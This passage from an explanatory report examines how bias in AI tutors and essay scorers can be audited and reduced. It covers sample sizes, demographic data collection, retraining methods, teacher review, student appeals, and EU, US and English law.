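n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two dropout rates. This gives 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 students per group. To detect 30% against 35%, the auditor would need nearly 1,400 per group.

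Having more students in the larger group doesn't make up for having too few in the smaller one. If the group with the 40% dropout rate is the smaller one, it needs about 190 students even when the other group has many thousands. More students are needed if the two groups are mostly in different classes, because one teacher's decision can make a whole class stop using the system. Comparing students within the same class reduces this problem.

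Groups defined by several characteristics at once are even smaller. Suppose a district has 4,000 students, of whom half are girls, 20% speak another first language and 10% have a disability. If these characteristics are unrelated, only about 40 students are disabled girls with another first language. If 30% of everyone else stopped using the tutor, the auditor could reliably detect a problem only if more than half of these girls stopped. Six yes-or-no characteristics would divide the district into 64 such groups, and testing them all would produce false alarms.

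*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses Bayesian estimates for groups too small for the usual tests, so that the result shows how uncertain it is. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) suggests testing whether the service is good enough for each group, rather than exactly equal across groups. Neither approach can make up for having data on only 40 students, but both discourage auditors from treating a lack of evidence as a finding of no bias.

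Small groups are easier to monitor for errors than for dropout, because each child stops only once but reads thousands of words. Suppose the tutor rejects, on average, 22% of the words the 40 girls read correctly and 10% of those other children read correctly. If the girls' individual rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error of their average is only 2.4 points, so the 12-point gap would be obvious.

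Even a very small group can sometimes reveal bias. McConvey and colleagues had 42 students of "unknown gender" in their test data. The published rates imply that 18 of them completed their programmes and that the model correctly predicted this for 12 (67%), compared with 97% of the women and 93% of the men who completed. The 95% range for the 67% runs from about 44% to 84%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But the college had combined non-binary students, students who declined to answer and students with missing records, so the result doesn't show which of these students the model predicted poorly.

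### Finding out who belongs to which group

Every comparison above requires knowing which group each student belongs to. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 people who worked on or near algorithmic fairness and found that practitioners often lacked the data they thought they needed. Schools have some of this group information, but seldom all of it. The Canadian college had data on whether students were the first in their family to attend for only 47% of students, so McConvey and colleagues left that comparison out.

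Asking students about their backgrounds is the most direct method, and it lets them describe themselves. In a course in Chile, all 55 students returned a form about gender, Indigenous background and working hours, which was built into assignment submission and let them skip any question. But the six Indigenous students included one Aymara and one Diaguita student, whom classmates could easily identify from a published breakdown.

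When fewer students answer questions about their personal details, those who don't answer may differ from those who do. Students who distrust the tutor may be unwilling to give it this information, and the audit would then underestimate distrust in their group. Auditors can partly check for this by comparing the dropout rates of students who answered and students who didn't, which requires no group information.

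A trusted third party can help find bias when a school holds students' group information and a company holds their usage records. Each sends its data to the third party under the same coded student numbers, and the third party returns only totals for each group. The school doesn't see the conversations, and the company doesn't learn which students have a disability. *Enabling responsible access to demographic data for algorithmic bias detection* (2022), from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), presented such intermediaries as a promising option, but the UK government's *Data intermediaries* (2025) still described challenges that limit their effectiveness. To protect privacy, a third party would also have to withhold totals for very small groups, which are often the ones an auditor most needs to check.

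An auditor can infer a student's group from a name or postcode without asking any new questions, but wrong inferences make real gaps look smaller. Suppose the true dropout rates are 30% and 40%, the groups are equal in size, and the inferred labels are right 80% of the time. The rates will then look like 32% and 38%, and the auditor will need almost 1,000 students per group to detect the gap, instead of 350.

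Inferred labels can also exaggerate a gap. If a tutor gives worse feedback to students with recognisably Black names, labels based on names will pick out the students it treats worst and miss Black students with names such as Emily. Names reveal almost nothing about disability. In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil rights organisation, Bogen (2024) urges great care with inference and recommends keeping inferred characteristics clearly separate from actual ones.

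For most schools, combining voluntary answers with a third party seems best. Postcodes could still be useful for comparing neighbourhoods, as long as nobody uses a student's neighbourhood as a stand-in for their race or income.

Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, question whether collecting more data is the right response. They argue that fairness techniques largely ignore who governs the data and how sorting people into categories affects them. A list of disabled students compiled for an audit could leak, or a school could later use it for something else. These risks are a good reason to limit access to the list and delete it after the audit, but not to abandon the audit.

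European law now takes a similar position. Amendments to the EU's AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, allow organisations to process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that organisations may do this only if synthetic or anonymous data would be inadequate, and that they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Companies still have to obtain the data from students or schools.

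A school with no information about students' demographic groups can still search for clusters of people with poor outcomes, a method Bogen describes. For the reading tutor, a teacher could list the children it most often corrects wrongly and look for what they have in common. This might be an accent, a speech impairment or a broken microphone.

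## What can developers and schools do when they find bias?

Several fixes reduce bias, but none has reliably removed it. The clearest before-and-after tests are of automated scoring, where retraining narrowed gaps in marks for English learners. Instructing AI systems to be fair has worked less reliably. No study seems to have tested whether any fix makes students trust an AI tutor more or keep using it.

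Bias is harder to fix because some students do need different teaching. A student with dyslexia may need shorter paragraphs, but an LLM given this information may also stop criticising the student's arguments.

### Should a tutor know a student's group?

The simplest policy is to give the tutor no group labels. MagicSchool comes close to this when it tells teachers not to enter identifying information, though probably for privacy as much as fairness. The case for withholding labels is strongest for race and gender, which don't show whether a student's paragraph needs more evidence. A teacher can disregard a Spanish-sounding name, but an LLM treats everything in its prompt as relevant, as Sparks explains. However, a tutor with no labels also wouldn't know that a child is blind, and would give that child written instructions.

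Tan and colleagues prefer to let tutors adapt to students' identities and needs, with safeguards. They think this could be better than "pedagogical 'blindness'" if developers define how the tutor should respond to each kind of information and publish that approach. Most platforms currently disclose neither their prompts nor their teaching priorities. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* similarly advises teachers to tell the AI which strategies suit particular learner profiles, and to check everything it produces. The best argument for adapting to students in this way is that schools often know about a need before the student has done any work. But Tan and colleagues did not test any safeguards, so it is unclear whether a model can use a label without also applying the stereotype.

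Katrina Sacurom, a fifth-grade teacher in Texas who built her own AI writing coach, told Sparks that she leaves out students' backgrounds and has the tool adapt its feedback to their work. She gives it her own marking criteria and a specific goal. For example, she might say that a student usually writes one to three sentences and should aim for four or five. This gives the model less information on which to base stereotypes, and the goal can change as the student improves. However, if a tutor isn't told that a student has dyslexia, the student might have to struggle through several long passages before it adapts. The tutor can also record a student's work incorrectly, as the reading tutor did when it misheard the child.

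These positions conflict less if a school tells the tutor what a student needs rather than which group they belong to. "Offer to read the text aloud" specifies what to change, whereas "has dyslexia" leaves the model to infer it. For an English learner, the school could instruct the tutor to explain grammar in simple words but comment on the student's argument as usual. Race, gender and income don't imply a particular need, so there is little reason to include them. This seems the best compromise, but nobody appears to have tested it.

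### Hiding labels and names

Leaving out a label prevents a model from responding to it directly. Hiding names should help less, because names had weaker effects in the essay tests, but it takes little effort. Software can replace a name with a placeholder before sending the work to the model, then put the name back in the reply so the student is still greeted by name.

The writing itself can still reveal a student's background. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, found that GPT-4o could to some extent infer from an essay whether the writer was a native speaker. Its scores for non-native speakers were less accurate when it correctly identified them as non-native. Recognising the group may have changed the scores, but essays with many unusual phrases may also be both easier to identify as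 non-native and harder to score, so the result doesn't establish the cause.

### Telling the model to be fair

A developer can instruct a model to apply the same standard to everyone, but *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* shows the limits of this approach. The researchers wrote 20 short essays in formal English, then rewrote each with informal language, non-native phrasing or grammar errors. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B scored them from 1 to 10. The prompt included a detailed rubric describing what each score required, and an instruction not to penalise grammar, style, informal language or non-standard English.

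Both models did so anyway. Llama scored the informal essays 1.9 points lower on average, and Qwen 1.2 points lower. The penalties for non-native phrasing were 1.35 points from Llama and 0.9 from Qwen. The average and effect size of Llama's penalty for informality imply that at least 16 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points. Answers in mathematics and programming lost little or nothing.

The study concludes that instructions failed to prevent bias, which is true of these two models. But it did not include the same test without the instructions, so the instructions may have made the penalty smaller. Rewriting an essay informally can also make its argument less precise, even if the writer tries to preserve the content.

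*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared several prompts for questions in African American English. Asking the model to answer as an expert teacher improved accuracy in both dialects, and more so in African American English. Telling the model to recognise the dialect also improved its answers in African American English, but slightly reduced its accuracy in standard English. On a general knowledge test with that instruction, GPT-4 still answered only 74.8% of questions correctly in African American English, compared with 81.7% in standard English.

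An instruction to avoid bias could also encourage overpraise. Tan and her co-author Lena Phalen told Fox News that they could only speculate about why the models favoured some groups with praise, but cited a hypothesis that training against bias introduces some positive stereotypes. No published test seems to have measured whether telling a model to criticise everyone's work equally changes how much feedback it withholds. A developer could run one cheaply by repeating a paired audit with the instruction added and checking whether the criticism is equal and still accurate.

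### Rubrics and score corrections

A fixed rubric at least makes the standard visible, but a longer one is not necessarily better. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that short, keyword-based prompts generally worked better than long rubrics when models scored several aspects of an essay separately.

The study also recommends having people score a small sample of essays, measuring how much too high or too low the model's scores are, and correcting its other scores by that amount. Very small samples were often enough for aspects such as grammar, but the quality of ideas and similar aspects typically needed much larger ones.

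Applying the same correction to every score cannot close a gap between groups. Suppose a model scores native speakers 0.3 points too low and second-language writers 0.7 points too low. If the groups are equal in size, the average error is 0.5. Adding 0.5 to every score leaves native speakers 0.2 too high and second-language writers 0.2 too low, so the gap is still 0.4. Separate corrections would close the average gap, but they would require data on each writer's group and would give identical essays from different groups different scores.

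### Retraining the model

Training a model to do its task well is not enough to make it fair. Training for good teaching did not bring the gaps in EduFair-Bench close to zero. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) used 12,100 essays by writers with 11 first languages to test an LLM that its developers had trained further to score essays. The model favoured writers from European-language backgrounds over those from East Asian ones, and the mix of essays in its training data did not explain the pattern.

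Training aimed directly at the gap has had better results. In *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, Fan and Yun (2026) retrained DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than those behind most AI tutors. They used a collection of about 30,800 essays and set aside a fifth for testing.

Their method trains the model on sets of three essays. For each native speaker's essay, the researchers found a match by a second-language writer with nearly the same human score, and a contrasting essay with a clearly different score. They did the same starting from second-language writers' essays. The model represents each essay as a point in space, and training reduces

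loss = max(0, distance to match − distance to contrast + 1)

If the match is 2.0 away and the contrast is 2.5 away, the loss is 0.5. The loss is zero when the contrast is at least 1 farther away than the match. The model therefore learns to place essays of similar quality together, whoever wrote them.

The table compares this method with two others. The gap is how much lower the model scored second-language writers than native speakers, relative to human scores, among essays that people had scored above 0.8 out of 1. Perfect agreement with human scores would be 1.

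| Repair | Gap | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103 | 0.728 |
| Giving second-language essays more weight in training | 0.094 | 0.732 |
| Training the model to hide the writer's group | 0.071 | 0.701 |
| Matched essays | 0.062 | 0.756 |

Matching essays reduced the gap by about 40% and improved accuracy, but lowered scores by about 0.03 overall. The published tables don't show how much of the improvement came from raising second-language writers' scores and how much from lowering native speakers'. About two-thirds of the second-language essays came from a separately scored collection, so essays with matching scores may not have been equally good.

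Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, addressed a shortage of high-scoring answers by English learners in the data used to train automated scorers. Few English learners get full marks on a written answer in California's eighth-grade science test, so a scorer learns what a top answer looks like almost entirely from other students. The researchers had GPT-4o combine the scientific content of other students' top answers with the style of English learners' writing, and a second model filtered out unrealistic results. For each of five questions, they added 20 of these synthetic answers to a training set of roughly 1,400 real ones.

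Before the repair, the gap in top marks between English learners and other students was on average 1.2 percentage points wider in the scorers' marks than in human marks. The synthetic answers reduced this excess to 0.7 points, while 20 extra real answers reduced it to 0.9. Repeating existing answers left it at 1.2, and paraphrasing them raised it to 1.3. Overall accuracy barely changed.

The synthetic answers did not always help. On one question, the extra gap grew from 1.6 to 1.7 points. The method also treats human marks as correct, so it can't remove the markers' own bias.

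Retraining has had more mixed results on dialect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to rate paired tweets in African American and standard English the same on traits such as intelligence and politeness. This reduced the differences on several traits when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it saw both versions together. Prompting also reduced bias in most cases, but less reliably. Harvey and colleagues criticised how the tweets in this collection were rewritten, so some of the original differences in ratings may not reflect dialect. Still, a retrained tutor could pass an audit of single essays and remain biased when a teacher asks it to rank two students.

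Developers can also change a model's internal activity while it runs. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between paired texts in African American English and standard English. The researchers then added a small amount of that difference at four of the model's layers whenever it processed text. This made six models more likely to continue African American English in the same dialect. The improvement was about twice that of the best alternative, and the models stayed largely fluent in standard English.

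This repair addresses which dialect a model tends to write in, not how well it teaches. Some students may not want a tutor to imitate their dialect, and the paper cites evidence that Black users want to choose when a model uses it. Developers could instead train a tutor to interpret a dialect without replying in it.

### What teachers can catch

Tan recommends that teachers review AI feedback before students see it. The Hechinger Report points out that this loses much of the speed that makes the feedback attractive. If 120 students get five comments each and a teacher spends ten seconds on each comment, the review takes 100 minutes.

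Du and colleagues cite evidence that teachers tend to forward AI feedback with minimal changes. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Education Week that teachers are also unlikely to spot a bias that appears only when many students are compared, because they don't make such comparisons in their daily work.

A minimum standard is easier to check than a difference between groups because the teacher doesn't have to compare students. A teacher can read a single set of comments, see whether it addresses the student's reasoning, and add a comment if it doesn't. This would catch some feedback withholding.

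Common Sense Media advises teachers not to use AI to write behaviour plans, progress reports or the formal support plans that American schools prepare for students with disabilities. Torney told Chalkbeat that companies should consider removing their behaviour-plan tools until they can improve them. MagicSchool says it instead adds disclaimers and review steps to its most sensitive tools. It is unclear how often these steps lead teachers to correct biased plans.

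### Letting students correct the tutor

An adaptive program can show students its estimate of what they know, which researchers call an open learner model, and let them challenge it. The misheard child could see that the tutor has rated her as unable to read "ch" words and ask for another check. A teacher could then listen to her read a few.

Letting students challenge the system's estimates could make those estimates less accurate if students underrate themselves, a risk that UPchieve's tests also suggested. A challenge should therefore trigger a short independent test rather than directly change the estimate. No study seems to have measured bias before and after giving students this control.

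### Starting help automatically

The SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* notes that general-purpose AI tools depend on the user to start each exchange. This favours students who already know when and how to ask. Offering help automatically might reduce that advantage, though opening Khanmigo's chat window automatically did not detectably change how often students used it. Students still had to think of a question, so a specific hint about their mistake might work better.

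Automatic help also depends on the tutor recognising mistakes correctly. In the worked case, the tutor marked the child wrong 30% of the time on skills she already knew. If every wrong mark triggered a hint, she would get an unnecessary one on 30% of those tasks. If the tutor waited for two wrong marks in a row, the chance of an unnecessary hint would fall to 9% for any two consecutive tasks. But a child who didn't know the skill and guessed right 20% of the time would get a hint after only 64% of such pairs of tasks, so some students who needed help would wait longer.

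### Restoring trust after a failure

Fixing a tutor's bias gives students a reason to trust it again only if they notice the change. Suppose an improved speech recogniser reduces the false corrections the misheard child receives in a 50-word story from about ten to one, while the tutor still corrects the five words she does misread. False corrections fall from two-thirds of all corrections to one-sixth. If she has stopped paying attention to corrections, she may not notice the improvement unless someone shows her.

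The developer should also correct her record. Otherwise, the old false marks would keep her estimated reading level low, and the improved tutor would continue to give her practice she doesn't need.

An honest explanation may help, but more detail is not always better. In an experiment René Kizilcec published in 2016, 103 students in an online course received grades that an algorithm had adjusted from other students' marks. Those who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. Giving them more information about the calculation reduced their trust again. The experiment involved disappointing grades rather than bias, so it is only indirect evidence about AI tutors.

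Letting students appeal may also help. Most students in the Chilean survey wanted either a way to appeal or a look at the grading tool's criteria, but the survey did not test whether either one restored trust. An appeal would probably help most if a person could change the result and the student learned what happened. Even if it didn't restore trust, it could correct an unfair mark and alert the developer to other students with the same problem.

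### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act treats some educational systems as high-risk, including those that evaluate what students have learned, even if the results only guide further learning. A tutor that assesses a child's reading to choose the next story could therefore count as high-risk, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) stresses that not every AI system used in education does. Developers of high-risk systems must check their data for possible biases and make sure people can oversee the systems.

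These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in education. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the new date. European data protection law already gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, though it may be hard to show that a tutor's estimate of a student's ability is inaccurate.

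Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars American schools that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. Title IX covers sex, and Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act covers disability and can require accommodations. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, which is unequal harm without proof of intent. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed such rules from its Title VI regulations. Federal action therefore seems less likely when a tutor merely works worse for one racial group than when a school knowingly treats students differently by race.

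In England, the Department for Education revised its product safety standards for generative AI in January 2026. In them, it asks suppliers to test products with a diverse range of users and to provide a formal complaints process. The standards are guidance rather than law, but the Equality Act 2010 prohibits schools from discriminating and requires them to make reasonable adjustments for disabled pupils. A school that removes disability labels from a tutor must still make sure that disabled pupils get the support they need.
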